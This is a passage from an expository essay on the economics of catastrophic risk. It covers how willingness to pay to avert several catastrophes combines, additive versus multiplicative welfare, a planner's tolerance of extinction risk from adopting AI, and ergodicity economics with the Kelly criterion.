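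Logarithmic utility, which has a curvature of 1, is an exception. Society can then judge each catastrophe separately and avert it whenever w is greater than τ. Halving consumption reduces utility by the same amount at any starting level, so one catastrophe no longer makes another worse. Catastrophes and costs still multiply consumption, but the logarithm turns the products into sums.

The results still hold when Martin and Pindyck let society reduce each catastrophe's frequency by any amount. Under their main assumption about costs, society should normally avert each catastrophe fully or not at all, with at most one averted partially.

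### Seven catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck apply the rule to seven real dangers. Their later slides, *Death and Destruction in the Economics of Catastrophes* (2017), add the willingness to pay for each project if the other six dangers did not exist. The table gives all figures as shares of consumption.

| Catastrophe | Cost | Worth with the others present, γ = 2 | Worth alone, γ = 2 | Worth with the others present, γ = 4 | Worth alone, γ = 4 |
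|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major pandemic | 2% | 15.9% | 12.5% | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| Climate catastrophe | 4% | 4.8% | 3.3% | 18.0% | 5.3% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 3% | 8.6% | 6.3% | 14.1% | 3.7% |
| Bioterrorism | 3% | 4.7% | 3.2% | 7.9% | 1.8% |
| Floods | 2% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 9.6% | 2.2% |
| Storms | 2% | 5.1% | 3.5% | 8.2% | 1.8% |
| Earthquakes | 1% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 0.4% |

With the other dangers present, every project is worth more than it costs at both curvatures, so a government that relied on this test would approve all seven. At a curvature of 2, however, the best policy leaves out climate catastrophe and earthquakes. At a curvature of 4, it includes climate catastrophe but leaves out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. The model's climate catastrophe happens only once every 250 years on average, but it removes 20% of consumption, and higher curvature gives such severe losses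 more weight.

The values of averting each of the seven catastrophes separately add up to 46% of consumption at a curvature of 2, but society would pay only 34% to avert all seven. At a curvature of 4, the separate values add up to 91%, compared with 44% for averting all seven.

Comparing the costs with the "alone" figures, which Martin and Pindyck call naive, selects exactly the best set of projects at both curvatures. This is partly because, in the model, averting a catastrophe is worth least when it is the only one left. A project that passes the "alone" test is therefore worth carrying out whatever else society does. The error comes from treating the other dangers as permanent when valuing each project, and then approving projects that remove them. The "alone" test can still be too strict. In the two-period example, each project's "alone" value is 33%, below its 35% cost, so the test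 would reject both projects even though society should carry out one.

By this formula, approving all seven projects is slightly worse than approving only the best five, but far better than approving none. At a curvature of 2, the best five are equivalent to a permanent rise in consumption of about 28%, and all seven to about 27%. At a curvature of 4, the figures are 51% and 48%.

The numbers are rough. The estimates for floods, storms and earthquakes are based on disaster records from 196 countries. The annual chance of nuclear terrorism is an average of published estimates that range from 5% to 50% per decade, and the cost of stopping pandemics is a guess. Martin and Pindyck leave out nuclear war and asteroid impacts, which are closer to the risks of ruin in the AI models.

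### When catastrophes kill

The 2015 paper treats deaths as lost consumption, counting a pandemic that kills 3.5% of people as a 17.5% fall in consumption. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, model deaths directly. In their model, one kind of catastrophe lowers everyone's consumption, and the other kills a random share of the population without changing the survivors' consumption.

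To value the deaths, they use the value of a statistical life, which is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of dying. Estimates average about seven times lifetime consumption. If s is this multiple, a death does as much harm as cutting one living person's consumption to a fraction

ε = (1 + s(γ − 1))^(1/(1−γ))

of its previous level. With s = 7 and a curvature of 2, ε is 1/8, so a death is equivalent to an 87.5% fall in consumption. An event that kills 5% of the population is then as bad as a 26% fall in everybody's consumption.

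Under this method, the losses from deaths add across people, so killing 10% of the population is twice as bad as killing 5%. A 20% cut in consumption, however, does more than twice as much harm as a 10% cut. If the formula applied to extinction, the death of everyone would be exactly ten times as bad as the death of 10%, the same equivalence that troubled Jones. Applying it that way would go beyond the evidence, since the value-of-life estimates come from choices about small risks. Martin and Pindyck warn that applying these estimates to the whole American population gives about $3,000 trillion, roughly four times the present value of 40 years of American GDP.

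The 2015 rule that benefits add does not hold when deaths are included. The model treats the dead as if they consumed a fraction ε of the normal amount, so a deadly catastrophe divides the population into two groups with different levels of consumption. A planner therefore has to calculate welfare separately for each combination of policies.

Willingness to pay still does not add. If society would pay w_c to avert falls in consumption and w_d to avert mass deaths, the amount it would pay to avert both is always less than

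w_c + w_d − w_c × w_d

In the lower-risk calibration, with a curvature of 3, society would pay about 10% of consumption to end the threat of pandemics and 23% to end that of economic contractions. It would therefore pay less than 31% to end both. About 40% of the value of preventing pandemics comes from the background risk of economic contractions. If the risks are assumed to be greater, society would pay 18% to end the threat of pandemics alone and 31% to end that of contractions alone.

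The value of life can also change which catastrophes society should avert. The 2017 slides compare a pandemic with nuclear terrorism, each costing 5% of consumption to avert. With s = 7, society should avert both, whether the curvature is 2 or 4. With s = 3 and a curvature of 4, averting the pandemic is worth 4.9% of consumption, so society should avert only nuclear terrorism.

### Climate damage and economic growth

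Climate economists also have to choose between adding and multiplying, but there the additive form usually calls for more caution. Weitzman (2011), in *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting*, compares two ways of combining consumption C with a temperature rise of T degrees. With a curvature of 2, and leaving out constants that do not affect decisions, they are

Multiplicative: U = −(1/C) × (1 + αT²)

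Additive: U = −1/C − αT²

where α sets the severity of the damage. The multiplicative form is equivalent to dividing consumption by 1 + αT². It suits damage that money can repair or replace, such as higher food prices and a greater need for air conditioning. The additive form suits losses that material wealth cannot easily replace, such as biodiversity and health.

Weitzman sets α so that 2°C of warming is as bad as losing 2% of consumption today. He then considers 4°C of warming in 150 years, with consumption growing by 2% a year and no pure time preference. People today would give up 0.4% of their consumption to prevent that warming under the multiplicative form and 7.5% under the additive form.

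The difference comes from growth, which makes people about 20 times richer after 150 years. In the multiplicative form, 4°C of warming still reduces their consumption by 7.5%, but this lowers their utility very little because they are rich. In the additive form, the loss of utility stays the same as they get richer, while extra consumption becomes less valuable to them, so they would give up about 62% of their consumption to reverse the warming.

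The additive form is more cautious only when people become richer. If they became poorer, a proportional loss of consumption would hurt them more than a fixed loss of utility. With logarithmic utility, losing a given proportion of consumption lowers utility by the same amount at every income, so the loss is already additive in utility.

According to Weitzman, Sterner and Persson tested a utility function equivalent to his additive form in DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the climate and economy. The additive function led to much stricter limits on emissions than Nordhaus's multiplicative version. Whether the stricter policy is right depends on how far wealth can replace what warming destroys.

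Weitzman became less committed to the additive form. In a first draft of Weitzman (2009), he suggested that it "may be more appropriate", but in the published version he claimed only that it may make just as much sense. In *What Is the "Damages Function" for Global Warming* (2010), he derived a more general utility function from two assumptions about risk aversion, with the additive and multiplicative forms as special cases.

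### Why compounding survival can still call for caution

When survival multiplies utility, the loss from ruin grows with wealth. In Weitzman's multiplicative form, by contrast, the loss from warming shrinks with growth. These results are compatible because warming multiplies consumption rather than utility.

The table compares the losses from 4°C of warming, under Weitzman's damage formulas, with the loss from a 10% chance of everyone losing one year of life. It calculates these losses using the earlier utility function, 7 − 1/c, with today's consumption set at 1.

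| Harm | Utility lost at today's consumption | Utility lost at 20 times today's consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Warming, multiplicative | 0.082 | 0.004 |
| Warming, additive | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| 10% chance of ruin, set loss | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10% chance of ruin, survival factor | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Both additive rows stay constant. Growth makes the multiplicative loss from warming smaller than the additive loss, because the lost consumption matters less to richer people, but it makes the multiplicative loss from ruin larger, as in the two-year example.

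The increase from 0.60 to 0.70 looks modest because utility is already close to its ceiling. Measured in consumption, the value of a year of life rises much more, from six years of consumption to 139. This effect leads to Jones's stopping rule.

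## Should the welfare of successive periods be summed or multiplied?

Jones, Growiec and Prettner, and Martin and Pindyck all describe planners who add up the utilities of successive years. Leaving discounting aside, such a planner is indifferent between 50 good years for certain and a coin toss between 100 good years and none. Bommier and colleagues call this neutrality "a very peculiar choice" when the risk is one of collapse, because a planner might reasonably want to avoid a history that ends very early. They show that a planner who adds and a planner who multiplies can save and invest in almost the same way, even when one would pay hundreds of times as much as the other to make collapse less likely.

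### Why only two forms remain

The argument starts from a result in Bommier's *Life-Cycle Preferences Revisited* about people who do not know how long they will live. The result assumes that the planner maximises expected utility and that preferences are stationary and weakly separable. Stationary means that the ranking of possible futures depends on neither the past nor the calendar date. Weakly separable means that, if there is no uncertainty, the trade-off between two dates does not depend on what happens at other dates. These assumptions leave only an additive and a multiplicative form for combining welfare across periods.

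Separability lets the planner rank histories that involve no uncertainty by their total utility, with or without discounting. Under expected utility, the planner can then rank gambles by the expected value of any increasing function of that total, and a function that flattens out makes the planner averse to risk. Stationarity requires, for example, that 50 good years that have already passed not change the ranking of gambles over the next 50. Among functions that are neutral or averse to risk, only a straight line and a flattening exponential curve meet this condition.

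The exponential curve also rules out impatience. If the planner discounted next year's utility by 1%, next year's gambles would look 1% smaller today than when they arrived. The planner would then be less averse to them beforehand than at the time, and would abandon plans made earlier.

For a history that collapses at date t, the two forms are

Additive: U = ∫₀ᵗ e^(−θτ) × u(c_τ) dτ

Multiplicative: U = (1 − e^(−εX)) / ε, where X = ∫₀ᵗ u(c_τ) dτ

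Here θ is the rate of pure time preference, X is the undiscounted total of utility up to the collapse, and ε is the temporal risk aversion parameter. Utility is zero after the collapse, so u measures how much better ordinary life is than what follows. The second formula is the continuous version of the product in the two-year example, because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. If θ and ε are both zero, the two forms are the same undiscounted sum.

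### What the temporal risk aversion parameter does

The value of ε matters only for gambles, because when the course of history is certain, a higher X is better whatever ε is. Suppose each year has a utility of 6 and ε is 1/600. A hundred years give a total X of 600 and a U of 379, so a coin toss between 100 years and none has an expected U of 190. A certain history of 38 years has the same U, so the planner would accept it in place of a gamble that lasts 50 years on average. If ε were five times as large, 14 certain years would be enough.

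This aversion is separate from γ, the curvature of utility. In the additive form, γ determines both how willing the planner is to shift consumption between dates and how much the planner dislikes gambles over consumption. The multiplicative form has a separate parameter for the dislike of gambles. The multiplicative form also differs from the log-growth rule, which concerns wealth that compounds along one path.

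Epstein and Zin separated the two attitudes in 1989, and economists often use their approach in finance and climate research. But *On Monotone Recursive Preferences* (Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand, 2017) found that several Epstein–Zin models violate monotonicity, the principle that a planner should not choose an option that turns out worse in every possible case. Risk-sensitive preferences, which allow both θ and ε to be positive, satisfy it. The additive and multiplicative forms are the two extremes of that family, but the cases between them require a planner to give up expected utility.

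### From the two forms to two discount rates

Nobody knows when society will collapse, so the planner has to average U over all possible dates. A moment contributes to U only if society survives to reach it. Expected utility is therefore the sum over time of each moment's contribution multiplied by the probability of reaching that moment.

In the additive form, the contribution at date t is e^(−θt) × u(c_t). In the multiplicative form it is e^(−εX) × u(c_t), where X is the utility accumulated up to t. If μ is the hazard rate, which Jones writes as δ, the probability of reaching date t is e^(−∫μ dτ). Collecting the exponents gives

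W = ∫ e^(−∫v dτ) × u(c_t) dt

with v = μ + θ in the additive form and v = μ + εu(c) in the multiplicative form.

If consumption and the hazard stay constant, these integrals come to

Additive: W = u / (μ + θ)

Multiplicative: W = u / (μ + εu)

and v is also the rate at which the planner discounts later consumption. The multiplicative planner has no pure time preference but still discounts the future. If society saves for later generations and then collapses, the early generations have gone without and nobody has benefited. That makes the worst history even worse, so a planner who dislikes such histories gives more weight to the early generations.

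### The same economy and a different price for safety

The two discount rates are equal when θ = εu(c). If utility is 6 a year and ε is 1/600, θ must be 1%. The additive planner would then also accept 38 certain years in place of the coin toss, but her reason would be that distant years count for less. As long as utility stays constant, each possible date of collapse has the same value under impatience as under temporal risk aversion.

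Evidence about saving and interest rates cannot be used to tell whether a society adds or multiplies the welfare of successive periods. Bommier and colleagues prove that the additive and multiplicative models have the same long-run capital, consumption and interest rate if nobody can influence the hazard. In their simulations, the paths towards those long-run levels are also almost identical, even after a 5% rise in productivity.

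The planners part ways once they can pay to reduce the hazard. The price of safety is the amount of current consumption that the planner would give up per unit of reduction in the current risk of collapse. With u′ for the utility of one more unit of consumption, constant conditions give

Additive: u / (u′ × (μ + θ))

Multiplicative: u / (u′ × μ)

The multiplicative price is higher by a factor of

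1 + θ/μ

Suppose utility is 6, θ is 1%, the hazard is 0.1% a year, and u′ is 1 when consumption is 1. The additive planner would then give up about 0.55% of a year's consumption to remove a one-in-100,000 risk of collapse this year. The multiplicative planner would give up 6%, which is 11 times as much.

The difference comes from the value of consumption, not from a greater fear of collapse. With matched discount rates, a given fall in this year's hazard raises W by the same amount in both models. But for the multiplicative planner, U can never exceed 1/ε, which is 600 here, so extra utility now brings U closer to that limit and lowers the weight of everything later. In the example, this cancels ten elevenths of the benefit of extra consumption, so the planner loses much less by giving up consumption for safety.

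The parameter ε doesn't appear in the multiplicative price, which equals what an additive planner with no impatience would pay. A multiplicative planner therefore discounts later consumption as an impatient person would, but pays no less for survival because of it. In the additive model, a higher θ both raises the discount rate and lowers the price of safety, so choosing θ to fit market interest rates also fixes how much society should spend to avoid collapse.

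The factor depends heavily on the hazard. With a θ of 1.5%, it is 2.5 if the hazard is 1% a year, 16 at 0.1%, 151 at 0.01% and about 1,500 at 0.001%. A plain-language summary of the work by Bommier and colleagues describes the value of risk reduction under the multiplicative model as "around ten times higher". With the same θ, a factor of ten would require a hazard of about 0.17% a year, far above the natural hazard of 0.001% that Bommier and colleagues assume.

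### A simulated climate collapse

To see how much this matters for policy, Bommier and colleagues built a small model of growth and climate change. Production releases greenhouse gases, and the hazard of collapse rises with the amount of carbon in the atmosphere. Warming does no other damage in the model. The planner can slow the build-up of carbon by accumulating less capital, which keeps the economy smaller, or by choosing cleaner but less productive technology. Under the model's emissions formula, which comes from Nordhaus's DICE model, cleaner technology that costs 10% of output cuts emissions by about 25%, and technology that costs 40% cuts them by about 75%.

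They fit output and carbon to DICE's path without climate policy and take a θ of 1.5% from Nordhaus. Utility has a curvature of 2.1, which reproduces DICE's initial saving rate of 22%. A collapse permanently lowers consumption to $1,000 per person a year, 85% below the starting level of about $6,500. At that starting level, a year of ordinary life instead of life after the collapse is worth about 6.2 years of consumption. This is close to the six years that Jones uses for the difference between life and death.

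They choose ε so that both planners face the same long-run interest rate when there is no climate risk. The value they report, 0.0014, does not fit their other numbers, which imply about 0.017. The two planners follow matching paths in the reported results, so the cause may be a misprint or a difference in units. Anyone repeating the simulation would have to resolve the discrepancy first.

The natural hazard is 0.001% a year, which gives society a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years. Pollution adds to this hazard under one of two schedules. In the low-risk schedule, it adds less than 0.001% a year if carbon doubles from its pre-industrial level, and 0.01% a year if carbon triples. In the high-risk schedule, the added hazard is 100 times as large, reaching 1% a year if carbon triples. Neither schedule is an estimate of the real danger. The table gives the best policy in each case.

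| Hazard schedule | Additive planner | Multiplicative planner |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Never adopts cleaner technology. Carbon stays close to its path without climate policy, and pollution adds about 0.01% a year to the hazard by 2150. | Adopts cleaner technology after 15 periods. Carbon never reaches double its pre-industrial level. |
| High risk | Keeps the dirty technology at first and makes a moderate adjustment later. The hazard is about 0.02% a year by 2100. | Adopts cleaner technology at once, at a cost of about 40% of output. Carbon stays at or below its 2010 level, and pollution adds less than 0.001% a year to the hazard. |

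In simulations under one calibration, the additive planner under high risk and the multiplicative planner under low risk follow similar paths. Bommier and colleagues conclude from this that switching from the additive to the multiplicative form has about the same effect as multiplying the hazard by 100. Because the comparison uses only one calibration, 100 is not a general conversion rate. The price of safety rises by a factor of about 100 only if the hazard is near 0.015% a year and θ is 1.5%.

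The March 2014 version by Bommier and colleagues keeps the same parameters, schedules and factor of 100. In the abstract of the 2015 journal article, they don't mention the factor and claim only "a much higher value of catastrophic risk reduction" and a stricter policy, so the number is best attributed to the working papers. They instead emphasise in the abstract that a fairly high discount rate can go together with large cuts in emissions. This matters for the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus. Stern supported strict climate policy with a θ of only 0.1% and criticised rates like Nordhaus's 1.5% as unethically high. A multiplicative planner can accept the interest rates that Nordhaus wanted to match and still cut emissions sharply.

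### How bad collapse is and how impatient people are

The assumed standard of living after a collapse can matter as much as the choice between summing and multiplying welfare. Lowering it from $1,000 to $500 a year has little effect on policy. Lowering it to $10, which Bommier and colleagues suggest could represent human extinction, has about the same effect as moving from the low-risk to the high-risk schedule. This is because, at the model's long-run consumption of about $24,000, the utility lost in a collapse roughly doubles in the $500 case but grows by a factor of about 160 in the $10 case.

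The $10 case is an extreme way to represent extinction. It values a year of life at the starting level at more than 1,100 years of consumption, whereas Jones values it at six. Growiec and Prettner's very low cutoffs arose for a similar reason. A later study, *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, notes that readers can interpret the collapse in the 2015 article as extinction. With Jones's valuation of life, the $1,000 case would fit that interpretation better than the $10 case.

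When Bommier and colleagues lower θ to Stern's 0.1% and choose a new ε to match, the additive and multiplicative paths become very similar, mostly because the additive planner becomes much more cautious. The two forms coincide exactly when θ and ε are zero, but 0.1% is still a hundred times the natural hazard, so the planners still value safety very differently. Their paths are probably also similar because the hazard rises steeply with carbon, with pollution adding at least ten times as much hazard at a tripling of carbon as at a doubling. Once both planners keep carbon low, further cuts reduce the hazard very little.

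### An illustration with a one-off AI gamble

The same formulas can describe a single decision about AI. The numbers in this illustration are invented. Utility is 6 a year and would rise permanently to 10 if society adopted a powerful AI system, but adoption carries a probability p of immediate extinction. The background hazard from everything else is 0.1% a year, θ is 1%, and ε is θ/6, so the planners agree about the value of the world without AI:

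6 / (0.001 + 0.01) = 545

For the additive planner, a successful AI raises this value to 10/0.011, or 909. The highest acceptable risk is

p* = 1 − 545/909 = 40%

For the multiplicative planner, the higher utility also raises the effective discount rate. Since εu is now 1.67%, the value of success is 10/(0.001 + 0.0167), or 566, and

p* = 1 − 545/566 = 3.6%

The cutoffs differ by the same factor as the prices of safety. Writing u₀ for utility today and u₁ for utility with AI, the multiplicative cutoff simplifies to

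p* = (1 − u₀/u₁) / (1 + θ/μ)

The numerator is the additive cutoff, and the denominator is 11. The additive cutoff does not depend on θ or μ, because both planners apply p to the whole future and the additive planner discounts both futures at the same rate. The multiplicative cutoff depends on both parameters, as the table shows.

| Background hazard | Additive cutoff | Multiplicative cutoff | Multiplicative cutoff if AI made utility unlimited |
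|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% a year | 40% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% a year | 40% | 3.6% | 9.1% |
| 1% a year | 40% | 20% | 50% |

In the last column, there is a limit to how much risk prosperity can justify, because the value of the whole history cannot exceed 1/ε even though utility within each year has no upper bound. A planner who thinks that logarithmic utility justifies too much risk in Jones's model could therefore limit that risk through ε instead of choosing a utility function with higher curvature.

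The table also shows that, oddly, the safer the world is without AI, the less risk the multiplicative planner will accept, with the cutoff approaching zero as the background hazard disappears. With almost no other danger, history will probably last long enough to come close to the ceiling anyway, so making each year better adds almost nothing. This caution is wise if a very long and modest history really leaves so little room for improvement; otherwise, it is a defect of the formula.

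Suppose instead that AI left utility at 6 but halved the background hazard to 0.05%. The value of the future would rise from 545 to 571 in both models, and both planners would accept a 4.5% risk of immediate extinction. For the jump in utility from 6 to 10, the multiplicative planner would accept less risk than this, while the additive planner would accept about nine times as much.

### Equal generations and the preference for avoiding catastrophe

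Interest rates don't show which form is right, so the case for either must rest partly on ethics. Pure time preference gives people less weight because they are born later. At a θ of 1.5%, welfare a century from now counts for 22% as much as the same welfare today. Bommier and Zuber (2008), in *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?*, offer the multiplicative form as a way to avoid this unequal weighting. When there is no uncertainty, their planner ranks histories by total undiscounted welfare, and so treats generations equally, but the planner still discounts when collapse is possible.

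The equality is limited in practice. If ε matches observed interest rates, later generations inherit about as much capital from the multiplicative planner as they would from an impatient one. They gain mainly because the multiplicative planner spends more to ensure that they exist.

Aversion to risk about total welfare also implies what decision theorists call a preference for catastrophe avoidance. A planner with this preference would choose a known number of deaths over a gamble with the same expected number, while Jones's planner is indifferent between the two. For example, if we apply the multiplicative formula to people instead of years, and ε times the population's total utility is 1, the certain death of 10% of people is as bad as a 6% chance that everyone dies.

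This can lead the planner to choose a policy that is worse for every individual. One policy might expose each person to a separate 10% risk of death, while another exposes everyone to a 9% risk that they all die together. In a large population, the first policy will kill very nearly 10% of people. Every individual is safer under the second policy, yet this planner chooses the first. Bommier and colleagues acknowledge this problem and credit Bommier and Zuber with the point that the planner may give up some individual expected welfare to reduce the aggregate risk.

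Concern for equality has the opposite effect. If 10% of people die and the rest live well, the outcome is very unequal, while a disaster that kills everyone leaves no survivors who are better off than the dead. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2010) proposes that a planner find, for each possible outcome, the level of well-being that would be just as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it, and then take the expected value of these levels.

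A simple version of this rule averages the square roots of people's utilities and squares the result. If 90% of people have a utility of 6 and the dead have zero, the outcome is as good as everyone having a utility of (0.9 × √6)² = 4.86. A risk p that everyone dies together gives an expected value of (1 − p) × 6, which equals 4.86 when p is 19%. A planner using this rule would therefore choose a shared 15% risk over separate 10% risks, although every individual would be in greater danger. Fleurbaey recognises a tension between aversion to inequality and respect for people's preferences before they know the outcome.

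A drawback of departing from neutrality in either direction is therefore that it overrides individuals. In these examples, only Jones's rule of adding expected utilities always follows each person's own expected welfare, by treating separate deaths and collective death alike. Bommier and colleagues object to leaving out any preference about catastrophes merely because the additive form is easier to use. Their simulations support that objection, since including the preference changed climate policy about as much as a hundredfold change in the hazard did. They do not claim that the multiplicative form is the right one.

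Other ethical choices can also have large effects. According to the Paris School of Economics' *How ethical choices shape policies in the context of climate risks?*, a planner with a strong preference for a large total population always adopts a more ambitious climate policy. When that preference is strongest, the planner almost always limits warming to 2°C, even if the risk of catastrophe is low. A stronger preference for redistribution between generations doesn't have a consistent effect, and at first it reduces efforts to limit emissions.

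Some principles that appeal to both sides still leave a choice between a sum and a product. One holds that the welfare of people who are already dead should not affect how a planner ranks policies for the living. *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013) combines this principle with Fleurbaey's method and finds that social welfare must then be either utilitarian, the sum of individual utilities, or a special multiplicative form. The multiplicative form allows any degree of inequality aversion, but only if individual utilities stay within a restricted range. That condition is harder to meet for a technology that could raise utility far above anything people have experienced.

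## Why can an average over time differ from an average over possible outcomes?

The planners discussed so far all take an ensemble average, meaning an average over every possible history, whether they add or multiply the welfare of successive years. But a person lives through only one history. When gains and losses compound, the ensemble average can grow while almost everyone's wealth shrinks in the long run. Economists accept this arithmetic but disagree about what it implies for decisions.

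### A coin toss with a rising average

The standard example comes from the physicists Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*. A gambler starts with $1 and repeatedly tosses a fair coin. Heads adds 50% to the gambler's wealth, and tails removes 40%. Expected wealth after one round is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

The tosses are independent, so expected wealth grows by 5% every round and reaches 1.05^T after T rounds.

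The wealth of a single gambler depends on the number of heads. With H heads in T rounds, it is

W = 1.5^H × 0.6^(T−H)

As the game goes on, the share of heads approaches one half. The growth factor per round therefore approaches

√(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949

which is a loss of about 5% a round. One head and one tail turn $1 into 90 cents, whichever comes first. To break even, a gambler needs heads on about 56% of tosses, which becomes less and less likely as the number of tosses rises.

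| Rounds | Average wealth | Median wealth | Chance of being ahead | Share of paths above the average | Part of the average that these paths supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.10 | $0.90 | 25% | 25% | 51% |
| 10 | $1.63 | $0.59 | 38% | 17% | 69% |
| 100 | $131.50 | $0.005 | 14% | 1% | 98% |

After 100 rounds, more than half of all gamblers have less than one cent. The average is still above $131 because the 1% of gamblers with at least 62 heads have so much money. The chance of being ahead moves up and down in short games, where one toss makes a large difference, but it eventually falls towards zero and is about one in 7,000 after 1,000 rounds.

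### What makes a quantity ergodic

Peters and Gell-Mann call a quantity ergodic if its expected value stays the same over time and its average along a single path converges to that value with probability one. In almost every model of growth, wealth is not ergodic because its expected value changes. It is more useful to ask whether some measure of the change in wealth is ergodic.

Suppose heads adds 50 cents and tails removes 40 cents, however much the gambler has, and the gambler can go into debt. The expected gain in this additive game is 5 cents a round. One gambler's average gain per round also converges to 5 cents over many rounds, so the change in wealth is ergodic. After 10,000 rounds, the expected gain is $500 and the standard deviation is $45, so almost everyone finishes close to the average.

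In the multiplicative game, the expected change is 5% of current wealth, so it differs between a gambler with $1 and a gambler with $100. The change in the logarithm of wealth is always either ln 1.5 or ln 0.6, and its expected value is

½ × ln 1.5 + ½ × ln 0.6 ≈ −0.053

Taking logarithms turns the product of growth factors into a sum. By the law of large numbers, the average of the terms in that sum converges to −0.053 along almost every path. This is the same 5% loss as before, since e^(−0.053) is about 0.95.

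Volatility therefore lowers long-run growth in a multiplicative process, even if expected growth stays the same. In the model of random growth that is most common in finance, the long-run growth rate of one path is

g = μ − σ²/2

where μ is the growth rate of expected wealth and σ is the volatility. If μ is 5% a year, a volatility of 20% leaves long-run growth of 3%, while a volatility of 40% makes it −3%. In an additive process, extra volatility has no effect on the long-run average gain.

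### From Kelly's gambler to a theory of choice

The log-growth rule began as a result about telephone lines. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, wanted to give a practical meaning to the rate at which a noisy channel carries information. He imagined a gambler who receives baseball results over a private wire before others know them and can still bet at even odds. Each result arrives correctly with probability q and incorrectly with probability p.

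If q is 60%, betting everything each time makes expected capital grow by 20% a bet. It also leaves the gambler broke after the first error, and the chance of getting through ten bets is only 0.6%. Kelly instead lets the gambler stake a fraction f of current capital each time. The long-run growth rate is then

G = q × ln(1 + f) + p × ln(1 − f)

which is highest when f = q − p. With a 60% wire, the best stake is 20% of capital. Expected capital then grows by 4% a bet, and a typical path grows by about 2%.

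Applying the same method to Peters and Gell-Mann's coin gives a best stake of 25% of wealth. Wealth then grows by about 0.6% a round on almost every path. The long-run growth rate falls to zero at a stake of 50% and is negative above that. The coin toss is therefore a good bet only for someone who can limit how much they risk each time.

Kelly denied that the rule depended on how the gambler valued money. He used the logarithm because it adds up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies. Kelly said that a gambler who could bet only one dollar a week and never reinvest his winnings should maximise expected capital instead. He also accepted that in a game with a fixed last round, the best stake would depend on how the gambler valued a fortune compared with being broke.

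His proof compared only gamblers who always stake the same proportions. Thorp (1975), in *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion*, credits Breiman with a much more general version. In 1961, Breiman, in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, allowed stakes to depend on everything that had happened so far. He found that the log-growth rule was best in two ways:

- As the target fortune rises, no other strategy reaches it in a shorter expected time, under a mild technical condition.
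- A gambler who persistently departs from the rule almost surely falls infinitely far behind someone who follows it.

Both results concern the very long run. Breiman found that other strategies do better than the log-growth rule when the number of plays is fixed and the gambler wants the best chance of reaching a target, though he considered the rule a good approximation.

Peters and Gell-Mann extended this betting rule into a general account of rational choice, which Peters restated in a widely cited 2019 article in *Nature Physics*. They propose that an individual should maximise the growth of wealth over time, and that an expected value is useful only if it matches what happens over time or if many people actually share their resources.

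### Matching the transformation to the growth process

To apply this proposal, an analyst first specifies how a gamble repeats and then looks for a transformation of wealth whose changes are ergodic. The transformation is wealth itself when repetition is additive and the logarithm of wealth when it is multiplicative. Maximising the expected change in the transformed quantity also maximises long-run growth.

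The resulting formulas are old. Seventeenth-century mathematicians maximised expected wealth, and Daniel Bernoulli proposed logarithmic utility in 1738 because an extra coin means less to a rich person than to a poor one. Peters and Gell-Mann also use the logarithm, but they justify it by multiplicative growth alone, without Bernoulli's psychological assumption.

Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, which they revised in September 2026, extend the method to other kinds of growth. If b(x) is the size of random fluctuations at wealth x, the transformation v(x) must satisfy

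v′(x) = β / b(x)

where β is a constant. This stretches or compresses the scale of wealth until fluctuations have the same size everywhere.

| Size of fluctuations | Transformation | Equivalent curvature of utility γ |
|---|---|---|
| The same at every level of wealth | x | 0 |
| Proportional to the square root of wealth | √x | 0.5 |
| Proportional to wealth | ln x | 1 |
| Proportional to the square of wealth | −1/x | 2 |

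The average growth of wealth must also fit the fluctuations in a particular way, so not every process has such a transformation. Where one exists, maximising long-run growth leads to the same choices as maximising expected utility with utility function v(x).

The function in the last row, −1/x, has the same shape as the utility function 7 − 1/c in Jones's model. On the time-average view, a curvature of 2 would be appropriate only if fluctuations quadrupled each time wealth doubled. That process is hard to take literally, because −1/x can't rise above zero. If it drifts steadily upwards, it reaches zero within a finite time, at which point wealth is infinite. The time-average argument therefore supports logarithmic utility much better than it supports the higher curvatures that make planners cautious in the AI growth models.

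Peters and Adamou draw a testable prediction from the mapping. If attitudes to risk come from circumstances rather than personality, people should behave as if their utility function changes when the growth process does. They cite recent experiments as robust evidence that this happens. They also argue that "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility". For example, a person with linear utility would accept the coin toss every round and almost certainly end up with less utility than they started with.

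The London Mathematical Laboratory's *Ergodicity Economics* website presents the wider research programme. According to the site, people are less irrational than behavioural economists have suggested, because behaviour that looks like a mistake when judged by expected wealth may be sensible when judged over time. The site also offers an explanation of why people and other organisms share resources.

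Suppose several gamblers play the coin toss, each with their own coin, and after every round they pool their money and divide it equally. In the long run, one gambler alone loses 5% a round, two lose only about 0.2%, and three gain about 1.6%. Pooling doesn't change expected wealth, but it lessens the fluctuations that reduce long-run growth. It would not help against a danger such as extinction, which affects everybody at once.

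### When one outcome is total ruin

Nobody goes bankrupt in the original coin toss, because removing 40% of a positive sum always leaves something. Suppose instead that each round has a probability p of reducing wealth to zero. Zero is an absorbing state, since multiplying it by any later growth factor still gives zero. If r is the growth factor in a round without ruin, expected log growth becomes

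(1 − p) × E[ln r] + p × ln 0 = −∞

As in the two-year example, no finite gain can offset this, however small p is.

The infinite penalty applies only to an exact zero. Suppose each round has a 0.1% chance of disaster, and wealth grows by 10% in the other rounds. If a disaster leaves 1% of previous wealth, long-run growth is still about 9.5% a round. If it leaves one billionth, growth is 7.7%. The remaining share would have to be about 10⁻⁴¹ before the growth rate fell to zero. A planner who applied the log-growth rule to humanity's wealth would therefore accept some risk of a collapse that destroyed nearly everything, but no risk of extinction.

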